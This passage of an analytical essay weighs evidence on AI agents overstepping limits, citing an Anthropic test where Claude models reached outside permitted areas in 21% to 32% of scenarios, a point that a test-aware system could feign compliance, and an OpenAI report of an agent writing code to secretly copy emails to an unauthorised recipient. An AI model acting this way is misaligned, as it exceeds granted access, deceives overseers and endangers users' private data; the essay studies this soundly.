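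Anthropic's results from November come from tasks closer to ordinary work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that the company gave its Claude models routine tasks in more than 1,700 simulated scenarios, each with something useful just outside the area where the model had permission to work. Recent models looked or reached outside that area 21% to 32% of the time, but rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the boundary and the rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

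A paperclip maker wouldn't respond to a rule in this way unless breaking it had become more likely to reduce the number of paperclips it could make. The drop therefore suggests that the models often overstepped because the limits were unclear, not because they were determined to get round them. It is weaker evidence about a system that recognises that it is being tested and is waiting for a better chance of success, because such a system would also obey the rules.

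According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI revealed on 18 November that an agent had written code to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, after a reset of the information it was working from. The agent never ran the code. This doesn't look like a deliberate attempt to gain power, or even to finish a task. OpenAI suspects it was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure. If that is right, there may be no goal for which the act was worth the risk, and weighing the act's risks and benefits to the agent would not have predicted it.
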